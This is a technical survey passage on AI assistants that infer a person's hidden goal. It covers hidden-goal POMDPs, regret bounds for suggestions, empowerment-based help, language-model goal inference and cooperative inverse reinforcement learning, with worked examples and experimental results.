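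An assistant that knew the goal would face an ordinary MDP, with the person's responses as part of how the world changes. If the goal could be any of eight dishes, there are eight such MDPs with the same states, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is in. The model is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the actor can't see the whole state. Only the goal is hidden here, and it stays the same for the whole episode, so the assistant needs only the present state and its current probabilities for the goals to decide what to do.

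This works because Fern and colleagues assume that the person's choices depend only on the current state and the goal. In an assistance game, the person would also consider what the assistant believes.

### When to help

Each time the person acts, the assistant updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example with the cup and the book. Suppose goals A and B are equally likely, and the person takes a step that has probability 0.8 under A and 0.3 under B. The assistant's belief in A rises to

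$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}\approx0.73,$$

and a second such step raises it to 0.88.

Suppose the person gains 2 from help with A if A is the goal and loses 3 if it isn't. If the assistant's belief in A is $b$, the person's average gain is $2b-3(1-b)=5b-3$, which is positive when $b$ is above 0.6. Before the first step, the person would lose 0.5 on average from help, so the assistant should do nothing. After one step the person would gain 0.64 on average, and after two steps 1.38.

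Even when helping now has a positive average gain, waiting can be better. After the first step, there is a 66% chance that the next one also points to A. If the assistant waits for the next step and helps only if it points to A, the average gain is $0.66\times1.38\approx0.92$, compared with 0.64 for helping now. But help often loses value with time, since the person may have already done half the work. If waiting one step reduced the saving from 2 to 1.5, the average gain from waiting would be 0.63, about the same as from helping now.

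### Learning how the person acts

The calculation needs the person's policy, and an assistant that has just arrived in someone's home or on their computer doesn't know it. Fern and colleagues start from the assumption that people are close to rational. They remove the assistant from the model, compute the long-run value $Q(a,s,g)$ of every action for every goal, and take as a first guess

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s,g)\propto e^{K\,Q(a,s,g)}.$$

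This is the logit rule again, with $K$ as the precision. The assistant then treats the guess as a small number of past observations. Suppose the guess counts as ten observations and gives an action a probability of 80%. If the person later takes that action in two out of ten real cases with the same goal, the estimate becomes $(8+2)/(10+10)=50\%$. The assistant can therefore be useful from the first day and still learn a person's habits, such as which of two equally short routes they prefer.

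The assistant waits until the episode ends and records what the person achieved, so that it knows which goal each action belonged to. These records also show how often the person pursues each goal, which the assistant can use to improve its prior.

### Approximate ways of choosing an action

Computing the best plan is usually too slow, especially when the assistant's model of the person keeps changing. Fern and colleagues use shortcuts instead. One is to solve the problem separately for each goal, which gives the value $Q_g(s,a)$ of assistant action $a$ if the goal is $g$ and the assistant knows it. The assistant then takes the average over its beliefs,

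$$H(s,a)=\sum_g P(g)\,Q_g(s,a),$$

and picks the action with the highest value. The formula is correct only if the assistant will know the goal for certain after this one action.

Another shortcut, called rollout, replaces $Q_g$ with an estimate from simulations. The assistant simulates taking action $a$ once and then leaving the person to finish alone.

Of these two shortcuts, the first overvalues waiting and the second, rollout, undervalues it. Suppose the assistant can help only once, in the example where the saving falls from 2 to 1.5 after a step. Under the first method, the assistant expects to know the goal a moment later, so it values waiting at 1.5 and helps only when $5b-3$ is greater than that, which requires a belief above 0.9. Under rollout, it assumes that if it does nothing now it will never help, so it values waiting at 0 and acts as soon as the belief passes 0.6. Under either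 method, the assistant would not give up any payoff to ask the person a question, because it expects either to learn the answer anyway or to make no use of it.

An assistant can reduce both errors by looking a few steps ahead. It samples goals from its beliefs, simulates what the person would do and how its beliefs would change, and uses one of the shortcuts only at the end of each simulated path. The computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

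### Why exact planning is hard

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. General POMDPs are just as hard, so having only the goal hidden doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case.

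The result holds even if every action has a fixed effect. Ordinary POMDPs with fixed effects are only NP-complete, but hidden-goal problems stay harder because the person's choices can still be random.

The proof turns a logical formula into an assistance problem. For example, with the formula "($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$)", the person's hidden goal is to make one of the two clauses true. The person sets $x$ by tossing a coin, and the assistant then sets $y$. If the assistant always makes $y$ the opposite of $x$, both clauses are true, so it succeeds without knowing which clause is the goal. When the person and the assistant take turns setting many variables, the assistant can always succeed only if it can make every clause true whatever values the person sets. Deciding whether it can do so is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

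In this construction, the person's actions give no information about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological. By contrast, a helper who sees somebody take flour and eggs off the shelf can already rule out most dishes.

### Suggestions that are free to ignore

Fern and Tadepalli get a much better result for a narrower problem, the helper-action MDP. For each action the person can take, the assistant has a matching helper action, such as opening the door the person is about to use. In every state, some of the person's actions are acceptable for their goal. If the helper action matches an acceptable one, the person takes it and saves 1. Otherwise the person carries on as before, with no penalty.

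Regret here is the number of suggestions the person refuses, since an assistant that knew the goal would have every suggestion accepted. Under the proposed policy, the assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done, and suggests the action that is acceptable for the largest share of them, weighted by the prior. Fern and Tadepalli call this policy myopic because it doesn't plan ahead.

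Each refusal rules out at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose eight equally likely goals remain. If the suggestion suits five of them and the person refuses it, at most three are left. If the suggestion suits only three, at most three are left after a refusal too, because the assistant suggested the most widely acceptable action, so whatever the person does instead can suit no more than three.

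Eight goals become at most four after one refusal, two after the next and one after the third, and the assistant then knows the goal. In general, if the true goal has prior probability $I_G(g)$, the number of refusals is at most $\log_2\frac{1}{I_G(g)}$. The average over all goals is at most

$$\sum_g I_G(g)\log_2\frac{1}{I_G(g)},$$

which is the entropy of the prior. For eight equally likely goals it is 3 bits. If one goal has probability 1/2 and the other seven share the rest equally, it falls to 2.4 bits. An assistant that doesn't know the prior can treat all goals as equally likely, and then the number of refusals never exceeds $\log_2|G|$. With a thousand goals, that means at most nine.

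No method can do much better in every case. Fern and Tadepalli describe a problem in which a person walks down a branching tree with a goal at the end of each branch, turning left or right with equal probability at each fork. With eight goals the person makes three turns, so any assistant is wrong 1.5 times on average. They leave open whether the true limit is nearer to this number or to the entropy.

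If only one action is ever acceptable for each goal, the myopic policy is optimal. The person will do the same thing whatever the assistant suggests, so the assistant can't learn more by changing its suggestions. If several actions are acceptable, a suggestion can change what the person does and therefore what the assistant learns, which makes optimal planning hard again.

The bound applies only to a person who never makes a mistake. The assistant rules out every goal for which the person's action would be unacceptable, so one wrong action eliminates the true goal for the rest of the episode. The theorem doesn't cover the logit people of the previous subsections, who take every action with positive probability.

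The model also assumes no penalty for a bad suggestion. Fern and Tadepalli list auto-complete and "Microsoft's infamous Paperclip" among the systems that fit the model. But the Paperclip became infamous because its suggestions annoyed people, so the assumption evidently failed for many users.

### Tests with people

Fern and colleagues tested their assistant on 12 computer science students in two game-like settings. In the first, a person crosses a grid of 49 cells to collect a resource such as wood, food or gold, and has to open a door to leave each cell. The assistant can open one door in advance. In the second, set in a kitchen, the assistant can do everything except pour ingredients or put them back, because pouring is irreversible. It can also take several actions in a row.

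| | Average saving in the person's actions |
|---|---|
| Doors: assistant opens one at random | 25% |
| Doors: first shortcut, fixed model of the person | 51% |
| Doors: rollout, updated model of the person | 55% |
| Doors: assistant that knows the goal | 78% |
| Kitchen: first shortcut, fixed model | 54% |
| Kitchen: rollout, fixed model | 64% |

The savings are measured against the fewest actions needed to finish alone. People make detours, so the assistant may have saved them more than this. Even an assistant that knew the goal could not reach savings of 100% with the doors, because the person always opened the first one.

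In the kitchen, the two shortcuts behaved as we would expect from the example with the thresholds. The first waited until one dish was much more likely than the others, while rollout helped sooner and saved people more work. Mistakes there probably did little enough harm to make helping early worthwhile.

Looking several steps ahead raised the saving with the doors from 54% to 62%, but the assistant took 2.6 seconds per action instead of 0.03. Looking ahead made no significant difference in the kitchen. These last tests used simulated people whose policies came from the students' recorded games. The look-ahead drew its samples from the same policies, so the assistant had a perfect model of the person, which no assistant will have in practice.

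A third test used records from real work. A program called the folder predictor suggests three folders whenever someone opens or saves a file. The data contained 810 such requests and 226 folders. The original program suggested folders once and considered only folders the person had used before and the folders containing those. Fern and colleagues changed it to revise its suggestions whenever the person ignored them and navigated on, and to give every folder some probability.

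| Average clicks to reach the folder | One suggestion | Revised suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Previously used folders | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Windows itself needed about 2.6 clicks, so most of the improvement came from the original program. The two changes together saved another 10%. The test used a simulated user who always accepted a useful suggestion and otherwise took the shortest route. Real users might overlook a suggestion, and the program would then treat the oversight as evidence about where they were going.

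### Larger sets of goals

A helper can check eight dishes one at a time, but the household tasks in *NOPA* have 661 different goals. These tasks include setting a table for one to three people, filling a dishwasher and stocking a fridge. A neural network proposes 20 goals based on how the room has changed, and a planner predicts what the person would do next for each one. If the person does something else, the helper discards that goal. When none are left, it gets 20 more from the network.

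The helper then scores small subgoals, such as "a plate on the kitchen table". Its score for subgoal $e$ is roughly

$$p(e)\,\max(L_M-L_H,\,0)-L_H,$$

where $p(e)$ is the share of the remaining predictions that include $e$, and $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the numbers of steps that the person and the helper would need to achieve it. A further term discourages the helper from moving things without need. A helper that knows the person needs plates, but not which table they are for, can hand the plates over and let the person decide.

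In 100 test episodes in apartments that the network had not seen, this method saved more time than any other method that had to infer the goal. A helper that knew the goal made the work 129% faster, so it took about 44% of the time the person would have needed alone. The main tests used a simulated person. In a smaller test, ten real people worked with the helper on ten of the episodes, and it did not perform significantly differently than with the simulated person. With only ten episodes, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

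The network in *NOPA* learned from up to 6,000 recorded tasks with known goals. *MindZero* (2026) aims to learn goal inference without goal labels. It tests this on the same household tasks and uses *NOPA*'s planner to choose how to help.

### Goals and biases together

A person who refuses good advice may have a different goal from the one the assistant assumes, or may be making a mistake. Suppose a tourist planning a day trip turns down a museum on the far side of the city. An assistant that assumes people choose sensibly will conclude that the tourist doesn't like museums, but the tourist may be reluctant to change a route they have already planned.

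De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, have the assistant infer the reward and the bias at the same time. It keeps probabilities for every combination, such as "likes museums, and resists large changes". It helps by giving advice, and the person makes the final decision. In their model, the person first picks an action $a$ alone, by the logit rule, and then switches to the advised action $a'$ with probability

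$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[Q(a')-Q(a)]}},$$

where $Q$ contains the person's possibly biased view of what each action is worth. With $\beta=1$, a person follows advice that seems better by 2 in 88% of cases, and advice that seems worse by 2 in 12%. An assistant with a wrong idea of the goal therefore does less harm by advising than by acting for the person, provided that the person can recognize bad advice.

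They tested this on two simulated problems. In the first, a tourist chooses among 100 sights, and about half the tourists refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After 18 or more interactions, the advised tourists had significantly better trips than tourists whose assistant learned their preferences and then planned for them. An assistant that inferred this bias also did better than assistants that assumed everyone or no one had it.

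In the second problem, the person decides how much of each of three products to make, and may be too optimistic or pessimistic about demand. Over 50 decisions, people earned 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice. An assistant that watched ten decisions and then took over earned 165.6, and one that took over with full knowledge of the reward earned 187.6. Advice therefore recovered almost all of the reward that people lost through bias and mistakes.

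The simulated people followed the assistant's model, with only its parameters unknown, so the assistant never met a bias it had not allowed for. De Peuter and Kaski also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that observations can't always separate a person's biases from their reward. For example, if every museum so far has been distant, the tourist who never visits them may dislike museums or may be biased against distant sights. The assistant can find out which only by suggesting a nearby museum or a distant sight of another kind.

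*More Than Irrational* (2025) extends the idea to people who forget. Its assistant estimates what the person currently believes and how limited their memory is. It can then suggest an action, remind the person of something they saw earlier, or leave them alone.

### When the true goal is not on the list

All these methods choose among goals that somebody has described in advance, at least in general terms. In the tests with doors and dishes, the program picked a goal from its own list and told the person to pursue it, so the list was always complete. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how an assistant could learn the set of goals from observation, since it never sees a goal directly. They suggest that a designer's list can be useful even if it has gaps.

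*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) objects that goal-inferring assistants need the full list of possible goals and past actions that somebody has labelled with the right goals, and that they take the person's policy as given. It adds that they ignore habits, because a single prior for everyone can't predict that a particular person will want coffee at 8 a.m. Only part of this objection applies to the hidden-goal MDP as Fern and colleagues use it. Their assistant does need the full list, but it learns the policy, gets its labels by seeing how each episode ends, and could easily let the prior depend on the person and the time of day. The robot in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) does something similar, keeping a record of when a particular user wants help and with what, and revising it after each day.

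Leaving the person's goal off the assistant's list is dangerous because the assistant can become confident in a wrong goal. The probabilities of the listed goals must sum to 1, so evidence that fits all of them badly still raises the probability of the one it fits best. Suppose the assistant lists only goals A and B and gives each a probability of 50%. The person wants something else and takes a step that has probability 4% under A and 1% under B. The assistant's probability for A then rises to 80%.

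One remedy is to add "something else" to the list. If it has a prior of 10%, A and B have 45% each, and a person with an unknown goal is equally likely to take any of four actions, then the same step raises "something else" to 53%, and a second one raises it to 89%. The assistant still can't tell what the person wants, but it can tell that it should not help with A. Similarly, the folder predictor improved when its new version gave some probability to folders the person had never used. It could also suggest those folders, since the computer has a list of them all.

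### Helping without inferring a goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, avoid the list altogether. Their assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person can affect where things end up. If $A_{1:T}$ are the person's next $T$ actions and $S_T$ is the resulting state, empowerment is

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p}\ I(A_{1:T};S_T\mid s),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that the actions tell us about the outcome, and $p$ is the way of choosing actions that makes it largest. If actions have predictable effects, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. A person who can reach two squares has an empowerment of 1 bit, and one who can reach eight has 3 bits. Opening a door too small to walk through adds nothing, and neither does opening a second door to the same room.

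They compared this with goal inference in a simulated grid, where heavy blocks surround a person and a robot can move them. The results for a person who starts in the centre were:

| What the robot assumed | Person reached the goal | Average steps if successful |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible goals, including the true one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Any square could be the goal | 50% | 2.3 |
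| No goals, only empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The robot that inferred goals failed when it put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited next to the block, the robot learned nothing more, and neither moved until time ran out. When the person started in a corner, behind two blocks instead of four, the success rates with wrong or very long lists were at least 90%.

The third row shows that a complete list isn't enough. With every square on the list, the robot was too uncertain to know where it could safely put a block. Its model of the person was also at fault. Someone who stands beside a block for hundreds of steps probably wants what is under it, but the robot didn't infer this. A better model might have solved the problem while still letting the robot infer the goal.

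Du and colleagues also tested a simplified measure with real people, who had to land a simulated spacecraft at a site that the assistant wasn't given. The assistant learned to keep the craft steady, and people landed successfully more often. An assistant that was given the landing site did at least as well.

Keeping a spacecraft steady helps wherever the person wants to land, but in many tasks having more options is of little use. Someone laying a table needs plates more than open doors. In *NOPA*'s household tests, a helper based on empowerment saved little time. This wasn't a direct test of the original method, because the helper picked the step that appeared most often in plans for randomly chosen goals. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by inferring a goal when the evidence is clear and otherwise keeping the person's options open. In the grid, switching to empowerment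 would have freed the person stuck beside the block.

### Assistants built on language models

A language model can propose goals that nobody has listed. The robot in *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (2026) watches for changes a person makes to objects in a workspace. A model trained on images and text then infers what the person is trying to do, and the robot helps without waiting for a request.

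A system that proposes goals freely still needs to track its uncertainty about them. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, CASPER, for failing to do this. CASPER uses a vision-language model to guess the intention of someone steering a robot, and once the guess is confirmed, the robot completes the task by itself. The 2026 method instead maintains several possible forms of assistance and refines them as the person continues to steer.

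People can also say what they want, and *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) combines their words with their actions to infer the goal. In the paper's example, someone asks for a quick Italian dinner, boils water and adds pasta. The robot can't tell whether the person wants red or white sauce, so it asks, and fetches a tomato when the answer is red. It asks only if it expects to learn enough to justify the interruption. In tests, this method gave more stable predictions and made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods it was compared with.

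In the example with goals A and B, an assistant that knows the goal can always raise the person's payoff by 2. After one step towards A, helping without asking raises it by 0.64 on average, so asking first can add at most 1.36. After two steps, asking can add at most 0.62. If an interruption lowers the payoff by 1, asking can be worthwhile after one step but not after two.

Language models are still unreliable at naming a whole goal. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a robot knows some of the conditions a person wants to bring about, and a language model has to name every condition. For example, the robot may know that the person wants block 5 on block 1, but not that they also want block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in hand. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen, found 88% of all the conditions and 75% of the hidden ones in a planning problem about rovers.

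Many of its complete answers were still wrong, because an answer counted as correct only if it contained every condition and nothing extra. If a model has an independent 88% chance of finding each of three conditions, it finds all three only 68% of the time. It may also add conditions the person never wanted, which the paper gives as a possible reason for the low scores. For an assistant, an invented condition may be worse than a missing one, because the person has to undo the robot's work instead of just finishing it.

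Conversations also make it less safe to assume that the goal stays fixed. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) keeps a fixed description of what the user wants and adds a second hidden part that records which aspects the user has revealed, refined or left implicit. A language model plays the user, so success shows how well an assistant understands that model, and people may reveal their aims differently.

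In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the user's goal changes during the conversation. An assistant that assumes a fixed goal is slow to notice the change, and the more evidence it has collected, the slower it is. Suppose a person in the earlier example takes two steps towards A and then switches to B. If the opposite step has probability 0.2 under A and 0.7 under B, two such steps make B the more likely goal. After ten steps towards A, it would take eight. An assistant can respond faster if it allows a small probability of a change at every step, but it will be less certain about the goals of people who never change their minds.

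## Whether the person is part of the environment or a player

In a hidden-goal MDP, the person's policy is a given part of the problem, like the states and the rewards. The assistant may have to learn that policy, but can't change it by choosing a different way to help. In an assistance game, the person's policy has to be found along with the machine's, and the goal is to find the pair that earns the most reward.

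Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as follows. Chance draws a starting state and a parameter $\theta$, which describes what the person wants and which only the person sees. At each step, the person and the robot see the state $s$ and choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$. They then see each other's action, and both receive the reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. A solution is a pair of policies $(\pi^H,\pi^R)$ that maximizes

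$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

The person's policy can depend on $\theta$, while the robot's can depend only on what it has seen.

In the game, the robot and the person share a reward, so the robot's payoff rises when the person gets coffee. A robot that instead copied the person's reward function as its own would get coffee for itself.

### Why a person might teach

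The argument for treating the person as a player has four steps:

1. The person knows $\theta$, gains if the robot learns it, and can choose actions that inform the robot.
2. What an action reveals depends on what the person would have done with other aims, and so on the person's whole policy.
3. If the person acts as an expert who ignores the robot, the robot's best response is to infer $\theta$ by ordinary IRL and act on the result.
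4. When the robot does this, ignoring it is not always the person's best policy.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, any gain for the person is also a gain for the robot. The best pair of policies is therefore not always for the person to demonstrate expert behaviour and the robot to infer the reward from it. One counterexample is enough to prove this.

In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Because it learns nothing further and the reward is linear in $\theta$, the robot should act as if $\theta$ were equal to its average value given what the person made.

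Suppose $\theta=0.49$. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. Experts do this whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5, so the robot's average estimate of $\theta$ is 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, they are worth 1. An expert would consider doing this only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5, when all three choices are equally good, so the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises to 51, because the person's items are worth 0.02 less but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

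Making one of each leads to a total of 51 whatever $\theta$ is. Two staples lead to $92(1-\theta)$, and two paperclips to $92\theta$. One of each is therefore best when

$$51\ge92(1-\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad51\ge92\theta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad\frac{41}{92}\le\theta\le\frac{51}{92},$$

or between about 0.446 and 0.554. A robot that knows the person follows this rule has no reason to change its responses, so neither can do better by changing alone.

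Averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the expected total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3. The robot responds to each action in the same way whether or not it expects teaching, so the whole improvement comes from the person's choice of actions. The example proves that expert demonstration isn't always best, but it doesn't show that a robot has to expect teaching in order to benefit from it.

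The same is true of the paper's larger experiment. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for half of the available time, after which the robot starts from a random place and moves alone. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest near a known point, and the robot infers the weights by maximum-entropy IRL. The teacher chooses the route $\tau$ that maximizes

$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2,$$

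where $\phi(\tau)$ contains the total features along the route, $\phi_\theta$ contains the totals the robot would expect from a person with weights $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be informative. In one case with two areas of high reward, an expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. The teacher visited both.

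Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights. The robot lost less reward after teaching, and its inferred rewards were closer to the true ones ($F>962$, $p<0.0001$). These measures leave out the reward the teacher gave up during the demonstration. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy person. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between rewards that have the same best route.

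### Finding the best pair of policies

When two actors share a payoff but have different information, finding their best policies is generally much harder than solving a POMDP. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is $\theta$, which the person knows from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a problem for an imaginary coordinator, who sees what the robot sees. At each step, the coordinator chooses the robot's action and gives the person a rule, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The coordinator then learns something about $\theta$ from the person's action.

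The coordinator faces a POMDP with $|\mathcal S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states, one for each combination of world state and $\theta$. The reduction shows that the robot needs to know only the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$ to act optimally. But the number of rules is $|\mathcal A^H|^{|\Theta|}$, which is 729 for three actions and six possible meals.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching through the rules. A plan $\sigma$ for the robot consists of an action $a^R$ and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each action the person might take. Once the plan is fixed, a person who wants soup can work out their best action without considering what they would do if they wanted a sandwich. The planner can therefore find the person's best action separately for each $\theta$. Working backwards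 from the last step, it calculates the value of the plan as

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=R(s,\theta)+\gamma\max_{a^H}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta).$$

For people who make mistakes, the maximum becomes an average over their likely actions, for example under the logit rule.

The test was a cooking task in which the person and the robot can each add one unit of an ingredient per step, and both get a reward of 1 if they make the right meal. With two ingredients and three recipes, the new method solved the game in 0.11 seconds, compared with 395 seconds for the older method. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

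In one case that Malik and colleagues examined, a sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. A person who ignores the robot might start with any ingredient for soup, or with meat or bread for a sandwich, so seeing bread raises the probability of a sandwich only from 50% to 60%. In the best pair of policies, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes and one who wants a sandwich does nothing, so the robot can tell which meal they want. Waiting doesn't delay the sandwich, because two cooks need two steps to add three units anyway. With three ingredients, the best pair always made the right meal, whereas ordinary IRL failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes.

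### What a fixed model of the person leaves out

The difference between the two models is easy to exaggerate, because a person modelled as part of the environment can still react to the machine. In a hidden-goal MDP, for example, the person can walk through a door that the assistant has opened. The person's policy can also include signals. If Fern and colleagues' assistant observed enough people who waited when they wanted a sandwich, it would learn to treat waiting as a sign of wanting one.

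A fixed policy leaves out how the person would respond to a change in the robot's plans. Malik and colleagues point out that a person who takes the robot's beliefs into account when planning will act differently depending on how the robot intends to respond. If we treat this person as part of the environment, the transition probabilities change whenever the robot considers a new plan, and the problem is no longer a POMDP.

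Suppose people in the kitchen never wait, because no robot has ever interpreted waiting as a request for a sandwich. An assistant with a fixed model of these people gives waiting a probability of zero, so it calculates no benefit from interpreting it that way. A planner that models the person as a player can infer that people would start to wait if the robot were going to interpret it correctly. More data on how people behave now would not reveal this.

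This assumes that people would find out what the robot understands. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their best pair of policies represents only what the person and the robot could achieve if they agreed on it before the person learned $\theta$. They accept that we can't program people to follow such an agreement, and leave for later work how the two would reach one.

A code can do great harm if the person and the robot have not agreed on it. In the office-supplies game, a person could make two paperclips to ask for staples, two staples to ask for paperclips, and one of each to ask for both. If the robot knew this code, the total would average 68.3, only 1 less than in the best pair. If it took the person's choices at face value, the average would fall to 23.9. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studies a robot that helps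 someone who is still learning which of several options is best. When the person's actions serve only as messages, the two can learn as well as possible, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot misreads the messages.

### When people do not teach

A more ordinary misunderstanding arises when the robot expects the person to teach and the person just does the task. Malik and colleagues simulated this in their cooking task with three ingredients and four recipes. When the person taught, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if the person made mistakes. When the person didn't teach, the pair made the right meal about 70% of the time, or about 40% if the person also made mistakes.

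Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a teacher for a literal person, who pursues the goal without trying to inform the robot, or to make the opposite mistake. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden. If it is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both take the pavement. When the person takes the pavement, a robot that expects a literal person lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third, and a robot that expects a teacher lowers it to zero. The first robot is too cautious if the person is a teacher, but the second may be certain of something false if the person is literal.

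Let $H_0$ be a literal person and $R_0$ the robot's best response to them. Let $H_1$ be a teacher, who does at least as well with $R_0$ as a literal person would, and let $R_1$ be the best response to the teacher. If $U$ is the shared payoff, then

$$U(H_0,R_1)\le U(H_0,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_1).$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to its own kind of person, and the middle one holds because the teacher improves on the literal person. In any game with a shared payoff, a robot that expects a teacher but meets a literal person therefore does at least as badly as one that expects a literal person but meets a teacher. Which robot to build also depends on how many people teach.

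Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people moving through a grid towards a goal. Each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions. The literal group was paid only for their own route, while the teaching group was also paid for how well a learner did after seeing it. As the theory predicts, a robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with the literal group than a literal robot did with the teaching group. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching when both were paired with the teaching group, though this difference was not significant.

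The robot that expected teaching did better than the literal robot when simulated teachers followed the teaching model exactly. But the literal model described 30% of the real people in the teaching group better than the teaching model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result with real people, because at 90% the robot that expected teaching would still have been ahead. People must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

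Giving the robot a more accurate model of how people teach didn't help. Milli and Dragan argue that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals, and they illustrate this with two goals and three actions. One model matches the frequency of every action exactly and another gets two of them wrong, yet the robot infers the goals better with the second model. (The paper's calculation has an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result.) The first model does worse only because the robot assumes that both goals are equally common, when one is twice as common in the data. With the right prior, the first model would do better. Real models are never exactly right, so the warning still applies to them.

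### Learning the goal in one step

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) replies that a robot that expects to be taught is more responsive to the person, which gives the person more control. Its example is a building game that starts with two stacked blocks. The person adds a third block, and the robot adds the last. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

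Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 20%. A literal person who wants A puts their block at the side, and one who wants B is equally likely to choose either place. Seeing a block at the side therefore raises the probability of A to one third, so the robot still completes B. It also completes B if the person puts the block on top, so someone who wants A can't get it whatever they do.

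If the initial probability of A is $b$, a block at the side can raise it to at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b},$$

which is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. The robot can't get past this limit by assuming that the person is more rational, because putting the block at the side is perfectly rational for both shapes.

A teacher who wants B puts the block on top and loses nothing by doing so, so a block at the side always means A. The method derives this convention in stages. It starts with a literal person and a slightly random robot that expects a literal person. It then works out how a teacher would act with that robot, and has the real robot interpret the person as that teacher.

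The randomness is necessary because, with a probability of 20% for A, a perfectly rational literal robot would complete B after either action, so a person who wanted B would have no reason to prefer putting the block on top. If the imagined robot has a precision of 1, putting the block on top is better for this person by about 0.44, in a game where the best outcome is worth 2. At a precision of 10, the advantage is only 0.0025. The convention therefore depends on the person noticing a possibly tiny advantage or finding the top a natural choice for some other reason.

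In this example, we can work out how often the pair would build the right shape:

| | Literal person | Person who teaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot expects a literal person** | 80% | 80% |
| **Robot expects teaching** | 60% | 100% |

The robot that expects teaching is right more often if more than half of people teach. It responds more to the person, but it also responds to choices that mean nothing. Half of the literal people who want B put their block at the side and get A. They could learn to put it on top next time, but they could never learn a way to get shape A from the literal robot. The reply is therefore more convincing when people use the same robot often and can see what it does.

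The paper proves that a single round of this reasoning finds the best pair of policies under two conditions. Each goal must have its own distinguishing action, and taking that action must not reduce the team's payoff below what it could have been if the robot had known the goal. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each side has. The office-supplies game doesn't meet the first condition, because three actions can't distinguish infinitely many values of $\theta$. The results for the blocks come from calculation, so they don't show whether people would adopt the convention.

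### Larger games with a fixed model of the person

Researchers applying assistance games to larger problems have often gone back to a fixed model of the person, which turns the game back into a POMDP. The model can still represent a person who knows that help is available.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called CLIPS. It assumes that the person makes a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, carries out their own part, and may say some of the assistant's part aloud. It also assumes that the person expects help but doesn't reason about what the assistant believes. For each possible goal, the assistant works out such a plan, checks how well it fits what the person has done, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person's words would be under that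 plan. If someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", the assistant can infer that they want three of each.

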